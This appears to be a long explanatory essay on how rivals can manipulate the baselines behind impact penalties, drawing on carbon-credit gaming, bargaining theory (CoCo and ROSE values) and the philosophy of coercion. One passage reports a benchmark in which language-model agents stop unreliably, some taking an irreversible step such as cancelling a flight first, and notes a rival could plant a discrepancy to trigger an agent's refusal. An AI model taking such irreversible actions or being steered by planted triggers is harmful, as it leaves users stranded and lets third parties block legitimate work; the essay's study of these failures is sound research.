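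Russian factories earned credits under weaker safeguards through Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme in which host countries mostly approved their own projects. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports on Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss's study of four plants. Three had safeguards that were later dropped, and the fourth never had any. One plant's rate of generating sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from a historical 2% to 16.9% after crediting began. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* also describes dramatic increases in waste gas between 2008 and 2013.

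According to SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, the same researchers also found that credits for about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide may not represent real reductions. That total covers the whole scheme, including projects that would have gone ahead without credits, so it doesn't measure how much firms gained by inflating their waste.

### Whether a strict baseline can absorb the gaming

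Munnings and colleagues accept that the CDM's rules created perverse incentives, but argue that other rules had the opposite effect. The baseline used each plant's lowest waste rate and stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so some plants destroyed gas that earned them no credits. For 12 plants in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, they concluded that these uncredited reductions probably came close to cancelling out the excess credits.

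This estimate depends on what the plants would have emitted without the CDM, which nobody could observe. The paper uses three projections for developing countries, and total HFC-23 emissions in the highest are over 70% above those in the lowest. If refrigerant production would have grown more slowly than expected, the fixed baseline was less strict than it looks.

The finding is compatible with Schneider's, because individual plants can respond to the credits while a cautious baseline keeps the total roughly right. But the firms that gain most from inflating their emissions may not be the ones that receive too few credits, so a strict baseline may correct the average without removing any firm's reason to manipulate the baseline.

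### A regulator that could not refuse

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that developers could exploit the CDM even if its board knew the true baseline. The developer first decides whether to start production, and the board then decides whether to issue credits.

Suppose a developer can build a plant that emits 100 tonnes and earns a profit of 5, or invest elsewhere for a profit of 10 and no emissions. Equipment costing 20 would cut the plant's emissions to 10 tonnes, and credits for the other 90 would sell for 45. Without credits, the developer would invest elsewhere. With them, building the plant earns it 5 + 45 − 20 = 30.

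The board would prefer that the developer not build the plant, and may announce that it won't issue credits to such plants. Once the plant is running, though, emissions are 100 tonnes if the board refuses credits and 10 if it issues them. The board therefore issues the credits, and the developer builds the plant because it expects this. Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help, since a developer who always produces gets its best result every time. He recommends giving the board a way to commit to withholding credits, or paying for the equipment directly from an international fund.

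The argument leaves out the buyers of the credits, who can use them to emit another 90 tonnes. If the board counted those emissions, issuing the credits and refusing them would both lead to 100 tonnes, so it would lose nothing by refusing. The model therefore fits best if the regulator looks mainly at the plant's own emissions. Still, the board faced a real dilemma. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the HFC-23 plants would emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the scheme, and were unsure whether plants would keep destroying the gas after the European and New Zealand bans.

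### Moving someone else's baseline

The mills, the stadiums and the refrigerant plants all inflated their own baselines. A mill that does this earns more because its measured reduction goes up. The rival at the lake changes the baseline used to calculate the agent's penalty, and it gains only if the agent responds by staying away from the lake.

That makes the rival's task harder, because it has to predict the agent's behaviour as well as the formula, but the rival may find it easier to avoid a charge of fraud. Rumford had to make its normal consumption look higher than it was, and FERC could treat this as fraud. A rival that really will take 60 units when the guard leaves has misrepresented nothing, so an investigator may find no false statement.

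The electricity cases most closely match a baseline that an agent learns from records. A rival that borrows extra pumps for a two-week trial is doing what Rumford did with its generator. Both do so because a short, known period determines how someone will treat them for much longer. The cases are good evidence that this kind of baseline is vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about whether a rival could profit from a standing order that it never has to carry out.

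Calel's developer is more like the rival in another way, because it profits from another party's predictable response. It creates a situation in which the board's best choice is the one the developer wants. But this argument is theoretical, and although it fits Schneider's data, the data don't show that developers reasoned this way.

### People who meet cooperative machines

Experiments can test more directly whether people take advantage of predictable restraint. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in which people played economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they were less willing to cooperate in return and more willing to exploit it, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. A 2025 follow-up found that people in the United States exploited cooperative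 artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while people in Japan treated the two about the same.

Pedestrians can exploit cautious vehicles in a similar way. In 2018, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled a pedestrian and a driver as players in a game of chicken. With a human driver, stepping into the road carries some risk that the car won't stop. If a self-driving car will always stop, the pedestrian can cross whenever they like, and the car moves slowly through the city. The car is in much the same position as a guard that lets people take small amounts, except that its restraint protects the person exploiting it. Many people would also welcome streets where pedestrians come first.

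The games show that some people exploit a machine they expect to be cooperative, even without a grudge against it. But the participants didn't have to work out a penalty or change a baseline, and the Japanese results suggest that the tendency isn't universal. Millard-Ball modeled what pedestrians could do, so we can't use that work to estimate how many would.

### Language-model agents that hold back

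Studies of language-model agents have mostly tested whether they stop when they should, without anyone trying to make them stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a faulty tool or a conflicting record, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing each score zero.

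The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks only weakly predicted how well it knew when to stop. Some agents declined to continue only after taking an irreversible step, as when an agent cancels a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, leaving the traveller without a ticket. The study dates from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

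A rival will find it harder to steer an agent by triggering its caution if the agent stops unreliably. But the paired design also shows how small a trigger can be. In one task, an agent has to check a document before writing a briefing from it, and the file is labelled 2024 while the official registry lists 2025. A rival with access to the registry could plant that discrepancy to stop a briefing it didn't want. Liu and colleagues created the triggers and had nothing to gain from the agents' refusals, so the benchmark measures how agents respond to such triggers, not how often an opponent would find and use them.

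The simulated nuclear crises mentioned earlier come closer, because GPT-5.2's opponents could respond to its predictable restraint and became more aggressive. But GPT-5.2 had no impact penalty, and its opponents had no baseline to move.

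## Baselines from bargaining theory that try to exclude threats

Two sides bargaining over a deal also have a baseline, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. It is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Like the world in which an impact-limited agent does nothing, it usually doesn't happen, but it affects what does. Each side therefore has a reason to manipulate it, and game theorists have studied how they would do this since the 1950s. Some newer work looks for a disagreement point that threats can't change. An impact baseline could likewise leave out anything a rival does only to influence the agent.

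### Choosing a threat to improve the deal

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, here called Ana and Ben. Ana makes $3 per customer and Ben makes $1. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80, and vendors who choose the same place split its customers equally. Without a deal, both go to the beach, where Ana makes $300 and Ben makes $100. If Ben went to the airport instead, they would make $680 together, but Ben would make only $80 of that, so Ana has to pay him to go.

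Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If they can pay each other, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal adds. The vendors' deal adds 680 − 400 = 280, so Ana gets 300 + 140 = 440 and Ben gets 100 + 140 = 240. In general, if M is the largest total the two sides can reach, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, side 1 gets

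M/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Ben would get 50 cents more from the deal if he could raise his own disagreement payoff by $1 or lower Ana's by $1.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations where threats can play a role. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the game in two stages. First, each side independently chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Then the bargaining solution gives the final payoffs. Each side chooses its threat for its effect on the deal, even if it would hate to carry the threat out. For the vendors, the best threat happens to be going to the beach, which both would do anyway.

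*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a distinction that Harsanyi and Selten drew in 1972 between fixed and variable threats. A threat is fixed if the situation determines what happens when the talks fail, and variable if the players choose it. At the lake, a pump on a timer is a fixed threat and the rival's standing order is a variable one.

Nash's game doesn't explain why anyone would carry out a threat that also hurts them. Abreu and Pearce study bargaining over many rounds, in which both sides keep acting and collecting payoffs until they agree. There is a small chance that either side is inflexible, meaning that it follows a preset plan instead of calculating, such as never accepting less than a certain amount. A calculating side can gain by pretending to be inflexible. The pretence works better the more the other side loses by waiting, so each side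 does best during the talks by hurting the other without losing too much itself. As the chance that a side is truly inflexible approaches zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game.

This result requires binding contracts and a set of possible preset plans that includes the one using Nash's threat, but it suggests that threats matter even when no rule forces people to carry them out. A later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), describes enforcing threats as much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's original game. A rival that keeps pumping while it negotiates with the town would be using this kind of threat.

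### The CoCo value

When the two sides can pay each other, Nash's solution and the other major ones from that period all give the same answer. Kalai and Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. They split any two-player game into two parts, using A and B for the tables of the two sides' payoffs. In the cooperative part, the two sides have identical interests and each gets (A + B)/2. In the competitive part, one side gets (A − B)/2 and the other loses the same amount. Each side's CoCo value is the best result in the cooperative part plus what that side can guarantee itself in the competitive part. For the vendors, the cooperative part is worth 340 to each, and the competitive part is worth 100 to Ana and −100 to Ben, which again gives Ana 440 and Ben 240.

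Now suppose Ben finds a way to sabotage Ana's cart wherever she sets it up, which would cost her $1,000 and him almost nothing. If the talks failed, Ana would end the day with 300 − 1,000 = −700. Her CoCo value falls to 340 + (−700 − 100)/2 = −60, and Ben's rises to 740. Ana would have to pay him the $600 she makes at the beach plus $60 from her savings, even though he never sabotages the cart.

This is an instance of a general rule in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. An option that its owner doesn't care about, but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, earns its owner $500. If everyone divided gains by the CoCo value, everyone would have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting one another, even if only to mention them in negotiations.

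The version for many players also depends on threats. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, every group plays a contest against everyone else, in which each side tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other's. A group has an effective threat if it can guarantee itself a positive difference. One axiom is that all players get the same amount if no group has an effective threat.

### The axiom that has to go

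Kalai and Kalai prove that only the CoCo value has all of these five properties. The two sides' values add up to the largest possible total payoff. Adding a constant to one side's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. A side that does better than the other in every outcome gets the larger value. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones doesn't change either side's value. Gaining an option never lowers a side's value.

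Diffractor argues that the last property must be dropped, and uses the game of Chicken to show why. Suppose one of the two cars was built without a steering wheel. The other driver can see that it will go straight, and has to swerve. If someone adds a steering wheel, the other driver can reasonably demand that both take turns swerving, so being able to steer leaves the first driver worse off.

The proof that the CoCo value is unique relies heavily on the same property, that gaining options can never hurt a player. If a player's only possible action is their threat, a sensible opponent would agree to give that player their CoCo value, since the alternative is to face the threat. By the property, the player must still get at least that much once they have all their other actions back. Diffractor objects that we might pay someone who was stuck with a terrible weapon by accident, but this is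 no reason to pay someone who could put the weapon down.

Kalai and Kalai included the property because they think it natural for an arbiter to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, since more options can increase the total. They acknowledge that ordinary competitive play violates it. Their reasoning makes sense when the new option is a better location for a hot-dog cart, but less sense when it is sabotage, which adds nothing to the total.

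### A fallback that both sides would really choose

Diffractor's first repair uses a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, so each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. The two sides then split equally what they gain over that point. If the talks failed, Ben would not sabotage the cart, because doing so would leave him slightly worse off. The disagreement point therefore stays at 300 and 100, and Ben gets 240 whether or not he has the option of sabotage.

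Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither player gains by deviating from it. Traffic lights work roughly like this. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

This repair has two acknowledged problems. One is that a game can have many equilibria, and the choice among them affects the deal. Suppose Ben can't sabotage Ana everywhere, but can set a trap at the beach that costs her $1,000 if she joins him there. If she expects no trap, both go to the beach, where Ana makes $300 and Ben makes $100, as before. If she expects the trap, she goes to the airport and makes $240, while Ben makes $200 at the beach. In both cases, neither would gain by changing plans alone, so both outcomes are equilibria and can serve as the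 fallback. Ben's share of the deal is $240 with the first fallback and $320 with the second, and mixtures of the two can give him any amount in between.

The other problem is how to handle more than two players. The usual approach is to give each player their Shapley value, but this requires knowing what each group of players would get without a deal. That depends on whether the players outside the group act together or separately. The CoCo value assumes they act together, while using best responses doesn't specify which they do.

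A small change in payoffs can also abruptly change a best-response fallback. If sabotaging the cart earned Ben even one cent, perhaps because he could sell a broken wheel for scrap, sabotage would become his best response. Ana's disagreement payoff would drop to −700, and Ben's share of the deal would rise from 240 to 740. A rival could exploit this by arranging to make a tiny profit from its most harmful option.

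### The ROSE value

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a later proposal by the same writer, avoids that jump. It is the average of two "initiative games", in which one side moves first and the other is known to do whatever is best for itself.

Suppose Ana has the initiative. She goes to the beach. Ben would follow her there to make $100, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport, where he makes $80. He ends up with $100 and she keeps $580.

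Now suppose Ben has the initiative. He goes to the beach, where Ana would make $300 by joining him. He pays her $60 to go to the airport instead, where she makes $240, and this leaves him with $140. Ana then offers a deal that increases their combined earnings. Ben will go to the airport, and she will make sure he still gets $140. The total is then $680, of which she keeps $540.

Averaging the two games gives Ana 560 and Ben 120. The general formula for side 1 is

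M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

where S₁ is the most that side 1 can extract by moving first. For each strategy side 1 could choose, take the best total that is still possible and subtract the most that side 2 could make for itself. S₁ is the largest of these differences. For the vendors, S₁ is 680 − 100 = 580 and S₂ is 440 − 300 = 140.

Ben gains nothing here from being able to sabotage Ana everywhere. If he used that option when moving first, the best total and the amount Ana could make for herself would both fall by $1,000, so the difference between the two amounts would stay the same. If sabotage earned him a cent, his ROSE value would rise by a cent. The table shows Ben's share in dollars under each rule.

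| Rule | No sabotage | Ben can sabotage Ana anywhere | Ben can set a trap at the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 240 | 740 | 320 |
| Best-response fallback | 240 | 240 | 240 to 320 |
| ROSE value | 120 | 120 | 150 |

### What is proved about ROSE

The ROSE value always divides the largest possible total, and small changes in payoffs have only small effects on it. No player gets less than they could guarantee alone, or more than their best outcome in the game without payments. Giving players buttons that destroy one another's payoffs does not change the value, as long as each button does the same damage whatever the victim does. Its inventor has proved all of this for any number of players.

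The first attempt to extend the two-player rule to many players combined it with the Shapley value in the obvious way. This fails in the example of a house with a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. If the bomb counts as a player that loses 1 by not exploding, its share is almost −1, which is too little to stop it from exploding. The final version avoids this by putting all the players in a random order and giving earlier players the initiative over later ones.

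This rule is provably the only one that resists threats and has four other properties, but only in the simple case where one side acts and the other can only pay. One of the four is that the side that acts never loses by gaining options, a restricted form of the property that causes trouble for the CoCo value. Nobody has an equally convincing proof for the general case. When players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the inventor hopes to prove that there is always at least one but hasn't done so.

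### Conditional threats and the baker

ROSE does not exclude conditional threats, as the trap at the beach shows. If Ben has the initiative and sets the trap, Ana will go to the airport without being paid, because joining him would now cost her $700. Ben keeps all $200 from the beach instead of $140. His average rises from $120 to $150, a gain of only $30 from a trap that could do $1,000 of damage. Under ROSE, the threatener's gain from a conditional threat depends on how much he benefits when the victim obeys. If the victim already obeys, threatening worse damage does not increase that gain.

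The inventor admits this weakness, which may be hard to remove because conditional threats resemble conditional bonuses. A $1,000 fine for going to the beach and a $1,000 reward for going to the airport give Ana the same reason to choose the airport. Ordinary protection also has this form. A householder who bars the door makes burglary less attractive without changing the burglar's other options. A guard who will close the valve if the rival pumps does much the same, so a rule that ignored every conditional threat would ignore guards as well.

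One objection to ROSE is that it gives too little to people who do nothing wrong, so an honest baker might struggle to make a living. Suppose a baker can either hand over a loaf or throw it away. He loses nothing by handing it over, so under ROSE a customer who values it at $5 has to pay him only one cent. Under the CoCo value she would pay $2.50, because his fallback of throwing the loaf away hurts her.

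The reply is that the baker should bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he won't start unless the customer commits to paying at least $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days when she does, which leaves him an average profit of one cent. This works only if he can reach his customers beforehand and they keep their promises. Without the power to threaten, the baker also loses much of his power to set a price.

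### Removing the rival's influence from the lake baseline

The best-response fallback could be adapted into an impact baseline in which the agent does nothing and each rival acts as it would if its actions could not influence the agent. This adaptation is new, and nobody appears to have tested it.

When the guard with the flat 40 points and λ = 1 is away, the rival can take 40 units, or 60 with extra pumps that cost 5 a day. If the guard is away with probability q, whatever the rival orders, the extra pumps net 20q − 5 a day on average, so the rival would hire them only if q were above 25%.

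A guard with no impact penalty would always be at its post, so q would be zero and the extra pumps would waste money. The baseline therefore assumes the order for 40 units and a lake with 60 left. Standing guard has an impact of 30 and scores 40 − 30 = 10, so the guard stays. The rival can still hire the pumps, but this no longer changes the baseline. The rival takes 10 units instead of 60 and loses the 5 it spent.

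The calculation depends on whether the rival expects the guard to stay or leave. If it expects the guard to leave, the extra pumps are worth hiring for their own sake. The baseline then falls to 40, standing guard scores −10, and the guard leaves as expected. An expectation that the guard will stay also confirms itself, so the problem of multiple fallbacks returns. Designers could avoid this problem by always calculating q for an unpenalised guard. Even then, this baseline wouldn't keep the guard at its post if λ were 2, because the guard would leave without any manipulation.

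The sluice is a better test because it requires distinguishing a rival that would drain the lake anyway from one that threatens to do so only to influence the repair agent. The rival commits to draining the lake if the agent refuses to, although the water is worth 50 to it and the fine for draining it is 60. If it could not influence the agent, it would leave the sluice alone, so the lake is full in the baseline. Draining the lake would therefore score the agent 20 − 100 = −80, so it refuses. If the fine were only 40, the rival would drain the lake for its own benefit, so the baseline would be an empty lake and the agent could go ahead with the repair. Turner's comparisons could not distinguish these cases because they didn't include the rival's reasons.

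The new baseline doesn't help against the crusher, because the boulders are already whole in the baseline and closing the valve does grind them up. To defeat that trick, the agent would also have to leave the rival's preparations out of its prediction of what will happen if it acts. That would be harmless with boulders, but if the valve were wired to flood a road, the guard would ignore the flood and people could drown.

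### What the agent would need to know

In the sluice example, the agent has to judge whether the water is worth more to the rival than the fine. It goes ahead if it is more than 80% sure that the rival would drain the lake for its own benefit, so the rival has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the water.

The rival can also actually change its motives. Suppose it contracts with a customer downstream to forfeit 15 if it doesn't deliver the water. Draining the lake would cost it 10 after the fine, but failing to deliver would now cost 15, so it would rather drain. The baseline is again an empty lake, so the agent opens the sluice, and the rival delivers the water without paying the fine or the forfeit. Schelling's house buyer used the same device when he made his bet.

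A commenter on Diffractor's post made the general point that a best-response fallback gives each side an extra incentive to change its preferences before bargaining starts. The agent could go back a step and ask whether the rival would have signed the contract if it had no influence over the agent. But the rival might have had a second reason for signing, or might have left the decision to a manager whose bonus depends on deliveries. Each step back requires the agent to know more about the rival's past. People often stop at some point and ask what the rival had a right to do, but that is a moral question that knowing the rival's motives doesn't answer.

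Another suggestion in the comments was to base the disagreement point on what happens when bargaining actually breaks down. Nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid, so the evidence would have to come from failed talks. In the lake example, it would come from days when the guard was away by accident. Records from those days could show that the rival took 60 units, but not whether it brought the extra pumps because it expected to use them or because it wanted to influence the guard.

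### When the rival refuses to budge

An agent with this baseline is in effect committed to ignoring threats, which is meant to discourage rivals who learn of it from making them. But a threatener can likewise commit to carrying out its threats whenever a target refuses, and targets who know this will do better to give in. Each side would like to fix its own policy and have the other adapt to it, and nothing in the structure of the problem favours the target.

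The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a possible failure in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may be locked in before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

One reply is to give in only some of the time. Suppose someone proposes how to split $10, and you both get nothing if you refuse. You think $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so a fair offer would have paid better. You still get your $4 most of the time. If the offer is $1, the proposer would keep $9, so you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

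The same method works for more dangerous threats. Suppose that in a game of Chicken the fair result is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100. If the other driver has committed to going straight on, you swerve 97% of the time. Their average is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 they would have got by playing fair. If you never gave in, you would crash every time you met such a driver.

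A guard with an ordinary fixed-policies baseline could use this method too. Suppose it leaves with probability r whenever the rival orders 60 units. The rival then averages 60r + 10(1 − r) − 5, compared with 10 if it keeps its old order, so hiring the extra pumps makes it worse off if r is below 10%. Even if the rival hired them anyway, the town would lose at most 15 units a day on average instead of 60. But the guard scores −10 each time it stays and 0 when it leaves, so the designers would have to commit it to the policy in advance, because an agent that maximises its score one day at a time would always leave.

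Partial concession does less damage than outright refusal when two sides have slightly different ideas of what is fair. It still requires an idea of what is fair and a good estimate of what the other side stands to gain. A target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't calculate a safe probability of conceding, and the advice in that case is to refuse.

Repeated offers cause more trouble. The proposer could ask for $9 and, if you refuse, offer an even split. You would accept the first offer about half the time, so the proposer would average about $7. You could refuse all opening offers and apply the rule only to the last one, but then you would need to know which offer is the last. You might also turn down someone who had honestly changed their mind about what the deal was worth.

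Partial concession also doesn't settle who has to adapt. A rival that never changes its order loses money against this guard, but it may keep going, hoping the town will change the guard's policy first. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours what it calls safe Pareto improvements, which are arrangements that don't depend on settling who adapts. For example, two sides could bargain exactly as they would have done, but agree that if the talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Both are better off, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

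The group warns that agents might make higher demands if they expect conflict to do little damage, and that agents will agree to such an arrangement only under certain conditions. These arrangements also leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. They could prevent a ruinous fight over the lake, but a rival that had gained an advantage by manipulating the baseline would keep that advantage.

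## Baselines set by rights, norms or expectations

The fallback from bargaining theory leaves out whatever a rival does only to influence the agent, so the agent has to judge the rival's motives. Designers could try to avoid this by basing the baseline on what the rival ought to do, or on what people would normally expect. Philosophers have compared these kinds of baselines since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a still-influential article on coercion.

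### Telling a threat from an offer

Threats and offers can have the same form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "your money or your life" could be a robbery if it comes from a man in an alley, but a life-saving offer if it comes from a drug company. To tell which it is, we compare the outcome the recipient would like less with a baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt for it. A travel agent who demands payment for a holiday is only making an offer, since people don't normally get holidays without paying.

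*Coercive Offers* describes a version of this that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let a be how good things are for the recipient if they comply, b how good they are if they refuse, and n how good they would have been without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if n > a > b and an offer if a > b = n. If a > n > b, it is a mixture that philosophers call a throffer. The paper objects that an unwanted offer, where b > a, is still an offer.

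Suppose the rival at the lake tells the town that it will pump out 40 units unless the town pays a fee worth 15 units. For the town, a = −15 and b = −40. If the rival would otherwise have left the lake alone, n = 0 and the proposal is a threat. If the rival would have pumped out 40 units anyway, n = −40 and the same proposal is an offer.

### Nozick's predicted and moral baselines

Nozick set the baseline at the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick distinguished the course of events we would predict from the one morality requires. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason says one day that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer relative to the predicted baseline, where the slave gets beaten anyway, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, where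 nobody beats him.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. Under this rule, the predicted baseline sometimes applies instead. Suppose a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 suddenly demands an unpleasant task as well. Nozick counts this as a threat, because the addict prefers the usual deal to the moral baseline, in which the dealer sells no drugs.

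Anyone can shift a predicted baseline by behaving badly for long enough. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Nozick's case of a drowning man whose rescuer demands money. The demand is a threat if the rescuer normally saves people, and an offer if he normally lets them drown. He could therefore make it count as an offer by first letting a few people drown. The rival could pump out 40 units a day for a month before asking for its fee. The inaction baselines used for impact penalties are also predictions, so they would include the pumping for as long as the rival seemed likely to continue.

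Repetition doesn't change a moral baseline in the same way, since a slave owner can't make beatings acceptable by giving more of them. A rival would have to change what people think it has a right to do. It might do this by using the lake for years without anyone objecting, particularly where the law turns long use into a right.

Nozick's preference rule would protect the town from a month of pumping, because the town prefers the moral baseline. But Michael Gorr questioned why the recipient's wishes should matter only when the other baselines disagree. If they always mattered, as he proposed, an electricity company that asked its customers to pay would be threatening them, since they would prefer free electricity. If designers gave an agent a baseline based on preferences, whoever stated those preferences would decide what counted as impact.

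### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than usual, but he has only made them a poorer offer. According to a second handout, *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. But he allows that refusing to supply something can be a threat when the proposer has someone in his power, meaning that the person badly needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price for it.

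Whether a proposal improves someone's position depends on how much of the proposer's conduct we remove from the baseline. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) describes a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there the next day. If we remove only the job offer, the man starves, so the offer improves his position. If we remove the kidnapping too, he is at home with better jobs to choose from. A second factory owner who finds the man on the beach and offers him the same job may be exploiting him, but in Zimmerman's view only the kidnapper is coercing him.

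A rival could exploit this by first making the town depend on it. Suppose a stream brings 40 units of water a day into the lake. The rival diverts the stream into its own reservoir, then pipes 40 units a day to the lake. If the baseline removes only what the rival does today, the piped water counts as a gift, and turning off the pipe merely ends the gift. The baseline has to remove the diversion as well to show that the town would have had the water anyway.

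To fix this, Zimmerman asks whether the proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in a better position that would otherwise be feasible. This test covers the island and the stream, but it makes the answer depend on motives again. In one of his examples, two prosecutors each charge a suspect with drug trafficking and then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. One brought the heavier charge because the evidence supported it. The other had a weak case and brought the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, although both did the same thing.

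### Wertheimer's three tests

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion, did not think one baseline suited every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on his work, describes three tests for setting the baseline. The statistical test uses what would normally happen without the proposal, the moral test uses what morality requires, and the phenomenological test uses how the proposal seems to the person who receives it.

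Suppose someone proposes to save a drowning man for $10,000. Under the statistical test, this is an offer, because the man would otherwise drown. Under the moral test, it is a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him for free. Under the phenomenological test, the answer depends on what the drowning man thinks is normal.

Wertheimer mainly relied on the moral test for law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a proposal as coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be and gave them no reasonable choice but to comply. A threat to tie someone's shoelaces together might meet the first condition but not the second.

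The table applies these baselines to the rival's demand for a fee, assuming that the rival has no right to the water and would not have pumped any if it could not have demanded a fee.

| Baseline | The rival demands the fee at once | The rival first pumps 40 units a day for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, or statistical | Threat | Offer |
| Subtraction | Threat | Offer if we subtract only the demand, threat if we also subtract the pumping |
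| Moral | Threat | Threat, unless the pumping has created a right |
| Phenomenological | Threat, if the residents see it as one | Offer, if the residents have got used to the pumping |

The phenomenological test may be the easiest to manipulate, because the rival could change how residents see the demand without pumping any water. For example, it could publish a history of the lake claiming that its family had always drawn water there.

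### Extortion and the default point

Armstrong, who proposed the failed-signal baseline with Levinstein, drew extortion as a short game. The blackmailer either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. The victim then resists or surrenders, and if the victim resists, the blackmailer either carries out the threat or backs down. For this to be extortion, the following must hold:

- The blackmailer does best if the victim surrenders.
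- The blackmailer does worse by carrying out the threat than by backing down or never making it.
- The victim does worse than the default both by surrendering and by suffering the threat.

The final condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, where each side also threatens to walk away. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong recalls arguing that extortion and trade offers differ little except in their "default point".

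People often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. In a pay dispute, a union may treat the company's usual pay as the default, while the managers treat it as staying profitable. A negotiator may also try to shift the default, for example by warning that he can't control his own army. Armstrong thought that picking some default was more important than picking exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know it. However, a rival who knows the default can also adjust to it.

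Using the diagram also requires deciding whose losses count. Suppose the rival again commits to opening the sluice unless the repair agent opens it. The town would keep a full lake by default and loses 100 units whether the agent gives in or refuses, so for the town this is extortion. With an initial inaction baseline, however, the agent scores 0 by default, 20 if it gives in and 0 if it refuses. An agent that looked for extortion by checking its own score would therefore classify the threat as a welcome offer.

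### Would the target do better by refusing?

A commenter on Armstrong's work suggested using reputation instead of a default to distinguish extortion from trade. The target of a proposal does better in trade if others know that it responds to such proposals, and in extortion if they know that it doesn't.

A passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you pay him $1,000. If we judge this against a default, it is trade when the default is that the child drowns, and extortion when the default is that people save drowning children. Under the reputation test, it depends on what the passer-by would do if he knew you would never pay. If he would rescue the child anyway, you do better by being known to refuse, so he is extorting you. If he would walk away, you do better by being known to pay, so he is trading.

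This result is uncomfortable because the more heartless man counts as the honest trader, which gives people a reason to become heartless. In a separate discussion of blackmail, a commenter noticed that other players could gain by making themselves more sadistic, so that their threats would look like offers. The commenter hoped to discount such changes by asking whether people would have made them without expecting anyone to respond. The agent would then again need to know why the rival had changed.

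Striking firefighters are a harder case, since the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering people. If threats are judged against a default point, the union is making a threat when the default is a working fire service at the old pay, and the city is making one when the default is a fair wage. Suppose the firefighters earn $200 a shift, would work for anything above $180, and want $230, while the city would pay up to $240. If everyone knew that the city would never pay more than $200, the firefighters would return to work, so under the reputation test the union is extorting the city. But if everyone knew that the union would never accept less than $230, the city would pay it, so the city is also extorting the union by holding out for $200. The test correctly shows that each side would gain by being stubborn, but it doesn't determine what a fair wage is.

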